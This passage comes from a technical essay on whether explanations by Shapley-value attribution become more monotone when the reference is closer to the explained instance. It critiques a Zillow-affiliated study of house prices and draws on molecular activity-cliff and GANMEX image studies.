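A more similar reference makes KernelSHAP's sampling error less of a concern, at least for smooth models. KernelSHAP's regression fits exactly if the features' effects add up, so its errors come from interactions between features. These interactions shrink faster than the attributions as the explicand and reference become more alike.

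A close reference can also reveal a real local effect with the opposite sign to the overall one. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of an explicand at a local minimum of the model, where the output is higher than the average over all the data but lower than at neighbouring points. The ordinary Shapley value is positive, while the value computed from nearby references is negative. If people expect a positive effect because of the overall trend, the sign-match rate will fall as the references get closer, even though the attributions describe the model correctly.

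A more similar reference can also hide other effects. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − exp(−5*x*), which rises steeply at first and is almost flat by *x* = 1. For an explicand of 1, the feature's attribution is 0.993 with a reference of 0, but only 0.004 with a reference of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch similarly warn that explanations that stay close to the data can miss a threshold far from every record, even if crossing it changes the prediction a great deal.

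### What counts as similar

All of this depends on how researchers measure similarity. Both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can behave oddly on housing data.

Euclidean distance depends on the units of the features. A house of 2,010 square feet and grade 4 is about 11 units from a house of 2,000 square feet and grade 8, while a house of 2,100 square feet and grade 8 is 100 units from it. The 2,010-square-foot house therefore counts as more similar, although it is far worse built. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, say 800 square feet and 1.2 grades, changes the distances to 3.3 and 0.1 and so reverses the order.

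Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the values if the features are left in their raw units. A house of 1,000 square feet and grade 4 has a similarity of 1 with a house of 2,000 square feet and grade 8, because all its values are half as large. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects references by a weighted cosine similarity, so the weights must also be chosen.

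Similarity is also hard to measure for categories such as the city. If each city has its own yes-or-no column, any two cities are equally far apart, even if they are neighbours. If the cities are numbered instead, city 3 is close to city 4 only because of the numbering.

With many features, there may be no close reference. Among 1,000 records with 100 independent, normally distributed features, the record nearest to a typical explicand is still about four fifths as far away as an average record. With two features, it would be only a few per cent as far. Real features are correlated, which makes the problem milder. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) selects a group of references by clustering the data on a reduced set of features, which makes close matches easier to find but lets the other features differ freely.

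Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also warn that Euclidean distance can mislead in many dimensions, and they recommend more powerful measures, such as distances obtained from a random forest. One common version treats two records as close if the trees often put them in the same leaf. That would be a poor choice for explaining the same forest. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region, so if two houses share a leaf, all their hybrids fall into it too. If they share a leaf in every tree, every feature gets an attribution of zero.

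A single similarity score also combines similarity on the tested feature with similarity on the other features, and these have opposite effects on the test. When the other features match, the calculation needs no hybrids. For two toy houses with the same grade, for example, it needs only the two real houses. But a close match on the tested feature leaves little signal. If a house of 2,000 square feet and grade 8 has a reference of 1,990 square feet and grade 6, floor area gets 2,100 dollars, which noise could easily exceed, and the calculation still needs hybrids. Comparable homes are usually similar in size too, which reduces the difference that a test of floor area relies on.

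A better test would match the houses on everything except the tested feature and let that feature vary widely. Correlated features limit how much it can vary once the others are matched. If *a* and *b* are nearly equal in all the data, no record has *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, so any real reference that matches the explicand on *b* nearly matches it on *a* too.

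## What did the house-price study find?

Only one known study has directly tested whether attributions become more monotone as explicand and reference become more alike. It is the February 2025 paper in which Xu, Chau and Burden introduced pairwise Shapley values. Chau and Burden work for Zillow Group, an American property company that publishes automated estimates of house prices. Xu, from the University of Notre Dame, did the research as an intern there. The three proposed the method, chose the tests and ran them, and Zillow has a use for price explanations that look sensible to customers. An outside check is therefore more valuable, though this is no reason to reject their numbers.

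### One forest and ten methods

The data cover more than 560,000 sales of single-family houses and townhouses in King County between 1999 and December 2023. Xu and colleagues trained their model on the sales from January 2020 to October 2023, validated it on those from November 2023 and tested it on those from December 2023.

An automated search tool chose the model, a random forest of 100 trees. Half of its predictions for the test houses were within 10.6% of the sale price, close to a published benchmark of 10.0%. For a house that sold for 800,000 dollars, 10.6% is about 85,000 dollars. That is about three times the 27,000 dollars that the pairwise method attributed to floor area in the example at the start. The attributions divide up the forest's prediction, including any error in it.

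The study compares seven ordinary methods with three pairwise ones, which use random, similar and comparable references. The ordinary methods are:

- a fixed reference of zero for every feature
- a fixed reference at a typical value, which the paper describes as the mean in one place and the median in another
- draws from each feature's range, using 100 samples
- the marginal approach with 100 training houses
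- the marginal approach with 10 cluster averages that summarise the training houses
- the conditional approach
- path-dependent TreeSHAP

The study's setup put some of these methods at a disadvantage. The conditional approach used 100 training records and 100 combinations of features, although even 20 features have more than a million combinations, so its attributions may contain considerable sampling error. The study used only the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which, unlike the interventional version, does not guarantee demand monotonicity.

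Xu and colleagues also trained models on polymers and on potential HIV drugs, where each feature is 1 or 0 depending on whether a molecule contains a particular substructure. They ran all the monotonicity tests on the house-price forest.

### Dollars per square foot

Xu and colleagues put the ten methods on one scale by converting the attributions of floor area into dollars per square foot, using the same ratios as for the sign-match rate. They plotted the results for 500 pairs.

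| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference of zero | 94.7 | 249.8 | −0.56 |
| Fixed reference at a typical value | 149.4 | 213.6 | −0.99 |
| Draws from the feature's range | 169.8 | 264.3 | −0.93 |
| Marginal, 100 houses | 172.1 | 238.7 | −1.08 |
| Marginal, 10 cluster averages | 259.9 | 270.0 | −1.24 |
| Conditional | 233.6 | 244.0 | −1.35 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 158.0 | 235.4 | −1.03 |
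| Pairwise, random reference | 190.5 | 135.2 | +0.47 |
| Pairwise, similar reference | 188.9 | 138.9 | +0.38 |
| Pairwise, comparable reference | 189.0 | 138.7 | +0.33 |

The ordinary methods give widely different values for a square foot. Even the two marginal versions, which are based on the same idea, differ by half. They also rank the features differently. Across the test houses, the version with 100 houses gives great weight to grade, while the version with cluster averages ranks floor area first.

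The three pairwise methods agree closely on the mean, and their ratios are much less spread out. The standard deviation is 139 dollars with comparable references and 239 dollars with the marginal approach using 100 houses, so fewer ratios fall below zero with comparable references. If the ratios were normally distributed, about 9% would be negative with comparable references and about 24% with the marginal approach.

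Much of this gap arises because the ordinary ratio also reflects differences in other features, which affect it most when two houses have nearly the same area. In a toy example, one house has 2,000 square feet and grade 8, and another has 2,010 square feet and grade 4. Against the shared reference of 1,600 square feet and grade 6, their areas are attributed 84,000 and 61,500 dollars. The difference of −22,500 dollars is due to the grades, but dividing it by 10 square feet gives an ordinary ratio of −2,250 dollars per square foot. The pairwise ratio is +180 dollars per square foot. A few pairs like this can dominate a standard deviation, and the paper doesn't say whether its table leaves out extreme ratios.

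The pairwise ratios still vary considerably. The ratio in the King County example, 63 dollars per square foot, is only a third of the average. When the ratio varies this much between pairs, a larger difference in area will often get a smaller attribution, even if both attributions have the right sign.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the positive skew of the pairwise ratios fits what people know about houses. But skew only describes which tail is longer. A method could have negative skew and still give every square foot a positive value, so the share of ratios below zero is a better guide.

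### Signs, matched features and a change in area alone

Xu and colleagues calculated the sign-match rate for floor area, grade and traffic noise. The pairwise methods had the highest rate for all three.

As with the spread, the design of the comparison favours the pairwise methods, partly because some features have the same value in both houses. Suppose traffic noise is the same for both houses in half the pairs, and every method gets the sign right in 90% of the other pairs. The pairwise methods automatically pass all the pairs with equal noise and score 95%. An ordinary method that gives the two houses slightly different attributions for noise fails all the pairs with equal noise and scores 45%, although it does just as well on the other pairs.

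The penalty varies among ordinary methods. With a reference of zero, two houses with no traffic noise both get a noise attribution of exactly zero, so the pair passes. The conditional approach rarely gives two equally quiet houses the same noise attribution, because it also credits noise for what it implies about other features.

Xu and colleagues measured this separately as the *dummy-pair ratio*, the share of matched pairs in which the ratio's numerator is zero. The pairwise methods always score 100%. The ordinary methods score lower, and the conditional approach scores particularly low. A low dummy-pair ratio isn't necessarily a fault, since ordinary attributions of floor area can rightly differ between two houses of the same size.

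Another test changed only the floor area of 500 test houses, in steps of 50 square feet up to 250 in either direction. With the pairwise method, the original house was the explicand and the altered copy was the reference, and the attribution of floor area always equalled the change in predicted price. The two differed with the marginal approach, and differed more with the conditional approach because part of the change went to other features.

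The pairwise result was guaranteed because the two inputs differ only in area. We should also expect the marginal result, since some of the price change is attributed to features that interact with area, as some was to grade when the toy house's area increased.

The same experiment could have shown how often the forest isn't monotone in floor area, which would have been more useful. It changes only the area, so this would just require counting the cases in which the forest predicted a lower price for the larger copy. Xu and colleagues plot the price changes but don't give that count. Without it, nobody can tell whether a wrong sign elsewhere in the study comes from the forest's response near real houses or from distant hybrids, and there is a clear way for similarity to help only if it comes from the hybrids.

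They also plotted the attributions of area, grade, traffic noise and a view of Lake Washington across many houses. The pairwise plots are easy to read because the attribution of area is positive when a house is larger than its reference. The ordinary plots show each house's own area but not what it is compared with. Much of this advantage comes from labelling, since a marginal plot showing how far each house was above or below the average area would be nearly as clear.

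### The similarity heatmap

To vary similarity step by step, which none of these tests does, Xu and colleagues grouped pairs by similarity score and calculated a Spearman correlation for each feature in each group. Their heatmap has seven rows, for similarities from 0.3–0.4 to 0.9–1.0, and five columns, for the combined bathroom count, whether the house is in Seattle, its condition, its grade and the value of its location. They conclude that monotonicity "generally increases" with similarity.

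For all five features, however, the correlation peaks at a similarity of 0.8–0.9 and falls in the most similar group. The paper doesn't discuss this fall, but it matters in practice because a rule that picks the nearest house as the reference will often select from that group when close matches exist. On this evidence, a fairly similar reference gives more monotone attributions than a very similar one.

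The heatmap probably shows Spearman correlations, since both the text and the caption say it does, although the text first describes the scores as the monotonicity rates of the earlier test, which were percentages of matching signs. The study therefore doesn't show how the sign-match rate changes with similarity. The correlation may rise because more signs are right, the attributions are in a better order, or more features match.

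For some of the features, we can work out how much matching alone would do. Whether a house is in Seattle can only be the same in both houses or differ by one step, and in very similar pairs the same is mostly true of grade and condition. Let *s* be the share of correct signs among the pairs that differ, and *p* half the share of pairs that differ. If the explicand has the higher value in half of those pairs, and none of their attributions is zero, then in a large sample

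$$\rho \approx \frac{2s-1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{p^2}{3(1-p)^2}}}$$

| Share of matched pairs | Correlation if all signs are right | Correlation if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Half | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If every attribution has the right sign but no pairs match, the score is only 0.87, because the difference takes just two values while the attributions take many. Adding matched pairs can raise the score by up to 15% even if the signs are no more accurate. The score for grade can rise more. Grade may differ by several steps in dissimilar pairs, and if the attributions were in random order among pairs with the same sign, the score would be about 0.75 even with every sign right. It would rise to nearly 1 once most pairs matched.

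Part of the rise in the heatmap is therefore probably automatic. Matched features can't explain the fall at the highest similarity, because very similar houses should have more of them, and they raise the score. The fall must come from more wrong signs, more attributions of exactly zero, or chance. The first two are plausible in a forest, where a small difference between houses can leave the prediction unchanged or have its effect hidden by irregularities in the predictions.

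Chance is hard to rule out because the paper doesn't give the number of pairs in each group. If the top group had 50 pairs, for example, perhaps only five differed in grade, three by one step up and two by one step down. The correlation would then be 1.00 if all five signs were right and about 0.6 if one was wrong. Pairs with the same grade make the sample look larger than it is, because the result depends on the few pairs that differ.

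All five features fall in the same group, but this agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. The same pairs probably supply all five columns, so one unusual set of pairs could lower every score at once. This could also explain the common peak at 0.8–0.9. Xu and colleagues treat uncertainty estimates as outside the scope of their work because, they argue, each attribution is a single value that inherits its uncertainty from the model. But a correlation across a sample of attributions has its own sampling error, and the heatmap shows no intervals.

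The heatmap omits floor area, which appears in nearly every other test in the paper. Floor area would have been especially informative because two houses rarely have exactly the same area, so matched pairs would have had little influence on its score. Traffic noise is also missing, because the heatmap covers only features that should raise the price.

Being in Seattle belongs to that group, but its expected sign is less certain than that of grade, because it may raise the price compared with a remote town and lower it compared with an expensive suburb. The data have separate yes-or-no columns for Seattle and Bellevue. When KernelSHAP compares a Seattle house with one in Bellevue, it switches these columns separately, so some hybrids are in both cities and others in neither. Similarity would help avoid these impossible hybrids, because more similar houses are more likely to be in the same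 city, but switching all the city columns together would avoid them for any pair.

The paper lists several ways to calculate similarity but doesn't specify which one the heatmap uses. Without that information, another researcher can't tell what a similarity of 0.85 means or choose references at that level for a different dataset.

### Random references did just as well for floor area

The table of dollars per square foot can also be used to check the effect of similarity, because it includes both random and similar references. If similarity made the attributions of floor area more monotone, fewer of the ratios should be negative for similar references. The normal-curve estimate of the negative share is about 8% for random references and about 9% for similar and comparable ones. The difference is too small to be evidence that similarity hurts, but there is no sign of a benefit.

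Xu and colleagues report that the three pairwise distributions don't differ significantly. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their own table contradicts them:

| Comparison | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Random and comparable references | 0.00041 |
| Random and similar references | 0.00016 |
| Similar and comparable references | 0.0184 |

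The first two are well below 0.01, the level at which they called the differences between ordinary methods significant.

The size of the difference implied by a *p*-value of 0.00041 depends on the number of ratios in the test. With 500 ratios per method, the gap would be about 13 percentage points. For example, 50% of the ratios might be below some value with random references and 63% with comparable ones. That difference would be noticeable and hard to reconcile with such similar means and standard deviations.

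The other *p*-values suggest that the test used far more than 500 ratios. For the marginal approach and the fixed reference at a typical value, the table gives 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵. With 500 ratios each, a *p*-value that small would require a gap of about 80 percentage points between the two distributions, which would then barely overlap. But their means are 172 and 149 dollars and both standard deviations are above 200, so they must overlap heavily.

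We can estimate the real number of ratios per method from the comparison between the marginal approach and comparable references, which has a *p*-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰². Normal curves with the means and standard deviations in the table differ by at most about 15 percentage points. A gap of that size gives such a small *p*-value only with roughly 10,000 ratios per method. With 10,000 ratios, the gap between random and comparable references is only about 3 percentage points.

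The test also assumes that the ratios are independent, which they aren't if the same houses appear in many pairs. In that case, the true *p*-values are larger than those in the table. Either way, the choice of reference seems to have made very little difference to the value of a square foot, even if the stated reason for that conclusion, a lack of statistical significance, is wrong.

Xu and colleagues present this as a strength, calling their approach "robust to the pair selection routine". But this robustness fits poorly with their other claim, that more similar references lead to more intuitive explanations. If a random house works as well as a comparable one, similarity can't matter much for floor area. It may still help with other features, or improve the order of the attributions without changing the average and spread of the ratios. The heatmap omits floor area, so it can't be used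 to check this for that feature.

The method's speed doesn't depend on similarity either. An explanation took 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.83 seconds for the marginal approach with 100 houses. Using a fixed reference of zero also took 0.08 seconds, so the method is faster because it uses one reference instead of many.

All of the monotonicity results come from one trained forest. A second forest trained on the same sales with different random draws would have its steps in different places, which could change the heatmap most for very similar pairs. If the model were constrained to be monotone in grade or condition, the rise in the heatmap might be much smaller or come only from matched features.

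Xu and colleagues submitted the paper on 18 February 2025, and no revised version, journal publication or independent replication appears to have followed. They released their code and data, so others could rerun the heatmap with floor area included and matched features left out, and report the number of pairs in each cell. This would show whether the rise and the fall at the top are real.

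## Does other evidence show an effect of similarity?

Studies of molecules and images provide closely related evidence, but none confirms that attributions become more monotone as the explicand and reference become more similar. The molecule studies come closest to testing this independently.

Chemists who develop drugs often work with a series of molecules that share a core and differ only in the groups attached to it. They call two molecules in a series an *activity cliff* if their potencies differ greatly. The atoms that differ presumably cause the gap, so a good explanation should give higher attributions to the differing atoms in the more potent molecule than to those in the less potent one.

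Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and Weskamp (2021), in *Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs*, turned this idea into a test. They found that attributions for older kinds of models tended to be better than those for deep neural networks, but no method worked consistently on molecules that the models hadn't seen in training. Later studies repeated the test on pairs that shared more and more structure.

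### The global direction score

These studies measure potency by the concentration of a molecule that halves the activity of its target protein. The scale is logarithmic, so a molecule that is one unit more potent does this at a tenth of the concentration. Only pairs of molecules that differ by at least one unit count as activity cliffs.

To score a pair, a program first computes an attribution for every atom in both molecules. For each molecule, it then averages the attributions of the atoms outside the shared core. The pair passes if the more potent molecule has the higher average:

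$$g = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(\bar a_i - \bar a_j) = \operatorname{sign}(y_i - y_j)\bigr]$$

Here ā is the average attribution of a molecule's differing atoms and *y* is its measured potency. Each pair scores 1 if the two signs agree and 0 if they don't, and the *global direction score* is the average over all pairs. Random attributions would score about 0.5.

For example, suppose two molecules have potencies of 8.0 and 6.5. The first molecule's differing atoms get attributions of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, which average 0.1. The second molecule's get −0.3 and 0.1, which average −0.1. The more potent molecule has the higher average, so the pair passes.

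Using average attributions instead of totals can cause false failures. If the more potent molecule has a group of ten atoms with attributions of 0.1 each, and the other has a single atom with 0.3 in the same place, the totals are 1.0 and 0.3, which is the correct order. But the averages are 0.1 and 0.3, so the pair fails.

A related score checks the sign of each differing atom's attribution separately. The sign should be positive in the more potent molecule and negative in the other. But the expected sign then depends on the other molecule, just as the sign for the toy house's floor area depended on the reference. A molecule with a potency of 7.5 is the more potent one when paired with a molecule at 6 and the less potent one when paired with a molecule at 9. Its atoms would need positive attributions in the first pair and negative ones in the second, which is impossible if each atom has only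 one attribution. Global direction avoids this problem because it only compares the two molecules' averages.

### Scores for more similar molecules

In *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023) computed global direction for 350 protein targets. They trained random forests and graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. They then raised the minimum share of structure that two molecules had to have in common, starting at 50%.

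The scores stayed broadly stable as this threshold rose. Once the molecules had to share more than 85 to 90% of their structure, the scores fell for every method:

- gradient times input
- Integrated Gradients
- CAM and Grad-CAM, which derive an atom's importance from the network's internal activity
- masking, which alters one atom at a time and records how the prediction changes, for both networks and forests

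Amara and colleagues also compared pairs that differ at one site with pairs that differ at several. The single-site pairs are more similar in this sense, but they didn't score higher overall.

Amara and colleagues don't explain the fall among the most similar pairs. It may come from the models rather than the attributions. Adding one small group to a molecule of 30 atoms leaves about 97% of the structure shared, and a network will often predict nearly the same potency for both molecules. If their measured potencies differ tenfold, the network has failed to predict the difference, and an attribution could describe the network perfectly but disagree with the measurements. We could check this by counting, at each threshold, how often the model correctly predicts which molecule is more potent, but the article gives predictive accuracy only for whole test sets.

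Better predictions don't always bring better explanations, though. *ACES-GNN* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 targets and reported a strong correlation between improved predictions and accurate explanations. But when Amara and colleagues changed how they trained their networks, the average prediction error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 units, while global direction improved for 60 to 66% of targets, depending on the attribution method. The new training taught the network to predict the potency gap from the differing atoms alone, which is close to teaching it to pass the global direction test.

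The fall could also come from averaging over fewer atoms. If the error in each atom's attribution is random, the average over ten atoms has about a third of a single atom's error, while the average over two has about 70%. Larger attributions could offset this, because a tenfold potency gap is divided among fewer atoms, but only if the model has learned the gap.

Chance also affects the scores more at higher thresholds, because fewer pairs qualify. In *ACES-GNN*, Grad-CAM's average score over the 30 targets was 0.71, but the scores for individual targets ranged from 0.53 to 0.88. For one target, the scores from ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging over 350 targets removes much of this noise, but a trend for a single protein could easily result from randomness in training.

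### Six kinases and ten thresholds

In the most recent study of this kind, *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (April 2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues trained networks for six kinases, enzymes that many cancer drugs target. They scored pairs at ten thresholds of shared structure, from 50% to 95%, but their main global direction results cover only three of the kinases.

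They used the thresholds to compare two ways of training the network. One adds a penalty called group lasso, which encourages the network to keep or discard whole groups of features together. Here the groups were the shared atoms and the differing atoms. The penalty raised the global direction score for all four attribution methods:

| Method | Increase with the penalty |
|---|---|
| CAM | 47% |
| Gradient times input | 15% |
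| Grad-CAM | 15% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8% |

These increases come from the penalty, not from similarity. Shi and colleagues plot the scores at each threshold but don't discuss whether the scores rise or fall as the molecules become more alike. They therefore state no trend to compare with the fall that Amara and colleagues reported.

Shi and colleagues also calculated a Spearman correlation between the attributions of the differing atoms and their expected signs. This correlation is closer to the house-price heatmap because it measures whether atoms that should raise potency rank above atoms that should lower it. It doesn't measure whether a larger effect gets a larger attribution, because the expected values are only +1 and −1. They again report improvements from the penalty rather than a trend with similarity.

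### Overlapping thresholds

The ten thresholds overlap, because a pair that shares 95% of its structure also counts at the nine lower thresholds. For gradient times input, Shi and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.002, the smallest that their test can give with ten thresholds, so the penalty must have raised the score at every one. These ten increases are not independent, because much of the evidence for each comes from the same pairs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the tests as a check on consistency.

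Overlap can also distort a trend. In this invented example, only the pairs that share more than 90% of their structure do worse:

| Shared structure | Pairs in this band | Score in this band | Score at this threshold and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–85% | 800 | 72% | 71% |
| 85–90% | 100 | 72% | 66% |
| Over 90% | 100 | 60% | 60% |

The last column starts to fall at 85%, although pairs that are 85 to 90% similar do as well as less similar ones. The fall that Amara and colleagues found above 85 to 90% could therefore come entirely from pairs that are more than 90% similar. The house-price heatmap doesn't have this problem, because each row covers a separate range of similarity.

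The number of pairs also exaggerates the evidence. For one kinase, Shi and colleagues formed 11,210 pairs from only 216 molecules. Each molecule therefore appears in about 104 pairs on average, so a poor attribution for one molecule can spoil many pairs.

The two studies also split their training and test data differently. Amara and colleagues kept any molecule in a training pair out of the test pairs. Shi and colleagues assigned each pair according to its first molecule, so the second molecule in a test pair may also have appeared in training. They warn that their random splits probably put very similar molecules in both sets, which makes the results look too good.

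### Similar molecules don't mean a similar reference

Even a clear trend in these scores wouldn't show what a closer reference does, because neither molecule is the reference for the other. The program explains each molecule separately and the score then compares the two explanations, so replacing one molecule with a closer match doesn't change the explanation of the other. The ratio that Xu and colleagues used for ordinary methods is similar, since they subtracted one house's attribution from another's.

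Suppose we did use one molecule as the reference for the other and calculated pairwise Shapley values. If the shared atoms had the same inputs to the model in both molecules, they would be matched features, and the differing atoms would receive the whole difference between the two predictions. Their total would then have the right sign whenever the model correctly predicted which molecule was more potent, so a test of that total would measure the model's accuracy rather than the explanation.

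A more useful test would use pairs of molecules that differ at several sites, where chemists have also measured the effect of changing each site alone. We could then check how well the attributions divide the difference among the sites, and whether they do so better when the molecules share more of their structure.

The molecule studies also compare attributions with measured potency, while demand monotonicity and sign monotonicity concern the effect the model has learned. A negative attribution for a group that raises potency is correct if the model has wrongly learned that the group lowers it. The measured truth is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues point out that a change at one end of a molecule can alter its shape or how it binds to the protein. The shared atoms may then be partly responsible for the difference in potency, although the test attributes all of it to the atoms that differ.

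The most similar pairs scored worse in both the house-price study and the study by Amara and colleagues, but this is weak support for a common pattern because the causes may differ. Steps or bumps in the forest's predictions can hide the small differences between similar houses. The molecules in an activity cliff differ at least tenfold in measured potency, even when they are very similar, and the model may have failed to learn this large difference.

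### Closer references for images

*GANMEX* does change the reference. The method explains why an image classifier assigned one class instead of another, for example why it classified a handwritten digit as a 0 and not a 6. In this example, the reference should be a 6 that looks as much like the original 0 as possible, so that only the strokes that distinguish them get much attribution. Such a reference is a *counterfactual*, a version of the input that the classifier would put in a different class.

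For an image *x* and a target class *t*, the method looks for the reference *x′* that minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert - \log R(x') - \log S_t(x')$$

where *R* is the probability that the image is realistic and *S*ₜ is the classifier's probability for the target class. The first term keeps the reference close to the original, the second keeps it realistic, and the third puts it in the right class. In practice, a generative network learns to produce images that approximately meet this goal, and the classifier helps to train it.

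A simpler choice of reference is the nearest training image in the target class. But images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, so even the nearest one can be far from the explicand. A generated reference can be closer, but it isn't a real instance, unlike the references for pairwise Shapley values.

The experiments used handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, and small colour photographs of objects such as ships and dogs. The table gives the average distance of each kind of reference from the original image, followed by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's monotonicity score for Integrated Gradients.

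| Reference | Digits: distance | Digits: score | House numbers: distance | House numbers: score | Objects: distance | Objects: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 9.28 | 0.118 | 26.52 | 0.129 | 29.04 | 0.008 |
| Nearest training image | 7.18 | 0.196 | 5.94 | 0.212 | 10.54 | 0.050 |
| Generated image | 7.17 | 0.264 | 3.42 | 0.248 | 6.89 | 0.042 |
| Random images, attributions averaged | 10.32 | 0.357 | 15.44 | 0.340 | 19.01 | 0.058 |

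The table as a whole doesn't support the idea that similarity helps, although the first three rows for digits and house numbers seem to. For digits, the nearest training image and the generated image are equally far from the original but score 0.196 and 0.264. For objects, the generated image is a third closer than the nearest training image but scores slightly lower. The averaged attributions have the best score on all three datasets, although random images are much further away than either of the close references.

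Unlike the other references, the all-zero image in the first row doesn't belong to the target class. Some of the improvement over zeros may therefore come from using a reference of the right class, even if it isn't especially close.

Other attribution methods also give mixed results. With DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network for the original and the reference, the scores on digits rose from 0.087 with zeros to 0.150 with the nearest image and 0.206 with a generated one. With occlusion, which replaces one pixel at a time with the reference's pixel, the scores on objects fell from 0.175 to 0.140 to 0.087 across the same three references.

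These scores compare the attributions within one image to the uncertainty that each missing pixel would cause, so none of them measures whether an attribution rises with its feature. Averaging may have done so well because that uncertainty is itself an average over many possible values of a pixel. Attributions averaged over many images are therefore likely to match it better than attributions from a single comparison.

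### What a close reference improved

The closer references did help locate the difference between two classes. One dataset in *GANMEX* consists of pictures of an object pasted onto a scene, such as a pizza in a bedroom. If two classes share the scene and differ in the object, the attributions should fall on the object. The test divides the average size of the attributions in the shared part by their average size in the part that differs, so a lower ratio is better.

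Across the whole dataset, the ratio for Integrated Gradients was 1.59 with zeros as the reference, 0.85 with the nearest training image and 0.75 with a generated one. Averaging over random images of the target class also gave 0.85, so using the nearest image had no advantage over averaging random ones here.

Part of the benefit of a good match is automatic, because when a reference keeps the original bedroom, the bedroom's pixels become matched features and get zero attribution. The nearest training image didn't always keep the bedroom. When only the object differed, it scored 0.85, worse than the 0.71 for a reference of zeros, probably because it often showed a different view of the same kind of room. A nearby reference helps most if it matches the explicand in the parts that are irrelevant to the comparison, and the nearest available instance by overall distance may not.

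*GANMEX* also varied how strongly the generator had to keep the reference close to the original. When the experimenters dropped this requirement for coloured digits, the generator often changed the colour as well as the digit, although colour was unrelated to the class. When they made it very strong for house numbers, the references became too similar to the originals to serve as examples of another class. The paper shows pictures for these settings but doesn't give a monotonicity score for each one, so we can't tell from it how the sign-match rate or the order of attributions changes with distance.

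We could also vary distance by using local sets of references, such as those that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose. We would explain the same houses with several neighbourhood sizes and calculate the sign-match rate for each. An average over larger and smaller neighbours can have either sign, but we could avoid this problem by comparing the explicand with each neighbour separately. That would also show whether the closest neighbours give worse results than those a little further away.

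## What does a passed or failed test say about the model?

A monotonicity test can fail because the model doesn't respond as expected, because the explanation misrepresents the response, or because the expectation is wrong. To tell these causes apart, we need to know something about the model or the attribution method beforehand. The most similar houses and molecules scored worse, but neither study shows whether the models or the attributions caused this.

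| What we know beforehand | If the attributions fail | If they pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model is monotone | The method or its estimates are at fault | The method worked in these cases |
| The method is monotone for every monotone model, and the calculation is exact | The model doesn't respond as expected somewhere, or the expectation is wrong | The model's wrong responses, if any, were too small to change the result |
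| Both | The program has a bug, or the test asks for more than the guarantee covers | Nothing new, since a pass was certain |
| Neither | The fault could lie anywhere | Two errors may have cancelled out |

An error in the model and an error in the attribution method can cancel out. Suppose a model computes *b* − 0.2*a*, and half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Raising *a* lowers the output, which would be a fault if *a* were floor area. But for the record (1, 1), the conditional approach gives *a* an attribution of +0.2, because a high *a* implies a high *b*. The sign looks right because the method credits *a* with some of *b*'s effect, which hides the wrong direction the model has learned for *a*.

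Chen gives a case in which the same expectation tests the attribution method when applied to one model and tests the model itself when applied to another. A payment more than 90 days overdue should add at least as much risk as one that is 60 to 89 days overdue. If the model's predictions follow this order, Integrated Gradients always preserves it in the attributions per payment, but the Shapley value may not. For example, in the model log(1 + 10*a* + 9*b*), a unit of *a* always adds more than a unit of *b*. With explicand (4, 1) and a reference of zero, the Shapley value gives *a* about 0.67 per unit and *b* about 1.25, while Integrated Gradients gives them 0.80 and 0.72, which is the correct order.

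Chen then explained a neural network trained on real credit records. For one applicant, both methods attributed less to each payment with the longest delays than to each payment with shorter delays. The Integrated Gradients result shows that the network breaks the rule somewhere between the reference and the applicant, which the Shapley result alone would not prove. The violation could be at an input with 1.5 late payments, which no applicant has, so it may matter less in practice than Chen's advice not to use the network suggests.

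### A pass that hid a fault

Chen then added one more payment that was 30 to 59 days overdue to the same applicant's record. The network's predicted probability of default should have risen, but it fell by 0.015. The Shapley attribution of these late payments still rose, so the explanation passed a test of demand monotonicity even though the model was not monotone.

This can happen because the applicant differed from the reference in eight features, so the Shapley formula puts only one eighth of the attribution's weight on the step that ends at the real applicant. The fall of 0.015 lowers the attribution by about 0.002, which small rises at the hybrids can easily outweigh. The Integrated Gradients attribution did fall, but that didn't prove a fault, because it can also fall for a monotone model.

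Xu and colleagues make this kind of inference from a pass when they take the high sign-match rates of pairwise attributions as a sign that their forest "is learning intuitive correlations". The inference is partly justified, because an exact pairwise attribution is a weighted average of the forest's responses. A positive attribution for a larger house therefore means that extra area raised the predicted price on average across the hybrids. But the average can hide wrong responses at the real houses, as it did for Chen's applicant. Matched features also raise the sign-match rate regardless of what the forest has learned.

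The inference also gives inconsistent results across methods. All ten methods explained the same forest, but the ordinary ones had lower rates. If a high rate showed that the forest had learned sensible relations, a low rate should show that it hadn't, and both can't be true. The differences must come from the methods and from how the study calculated the ratios.

When Xu and colleagues discuss similarity, they reason in the other direction, saying that higher scores suggest more intuitive explanations, "assuming the base model has learned the expected relationship". The same attributions can't be used both to establish that the forest is sound and, by assuming that it is, to show that the explanations are good. Doing both requires some independent evidence about the forest.

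### From the attribution back to the model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove how little an attribution may reveal about a model's response. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes as one feature moves within a small range around its present value. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two possibilities, such as a rising or a falling output.

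Their main theorem has three conditions:

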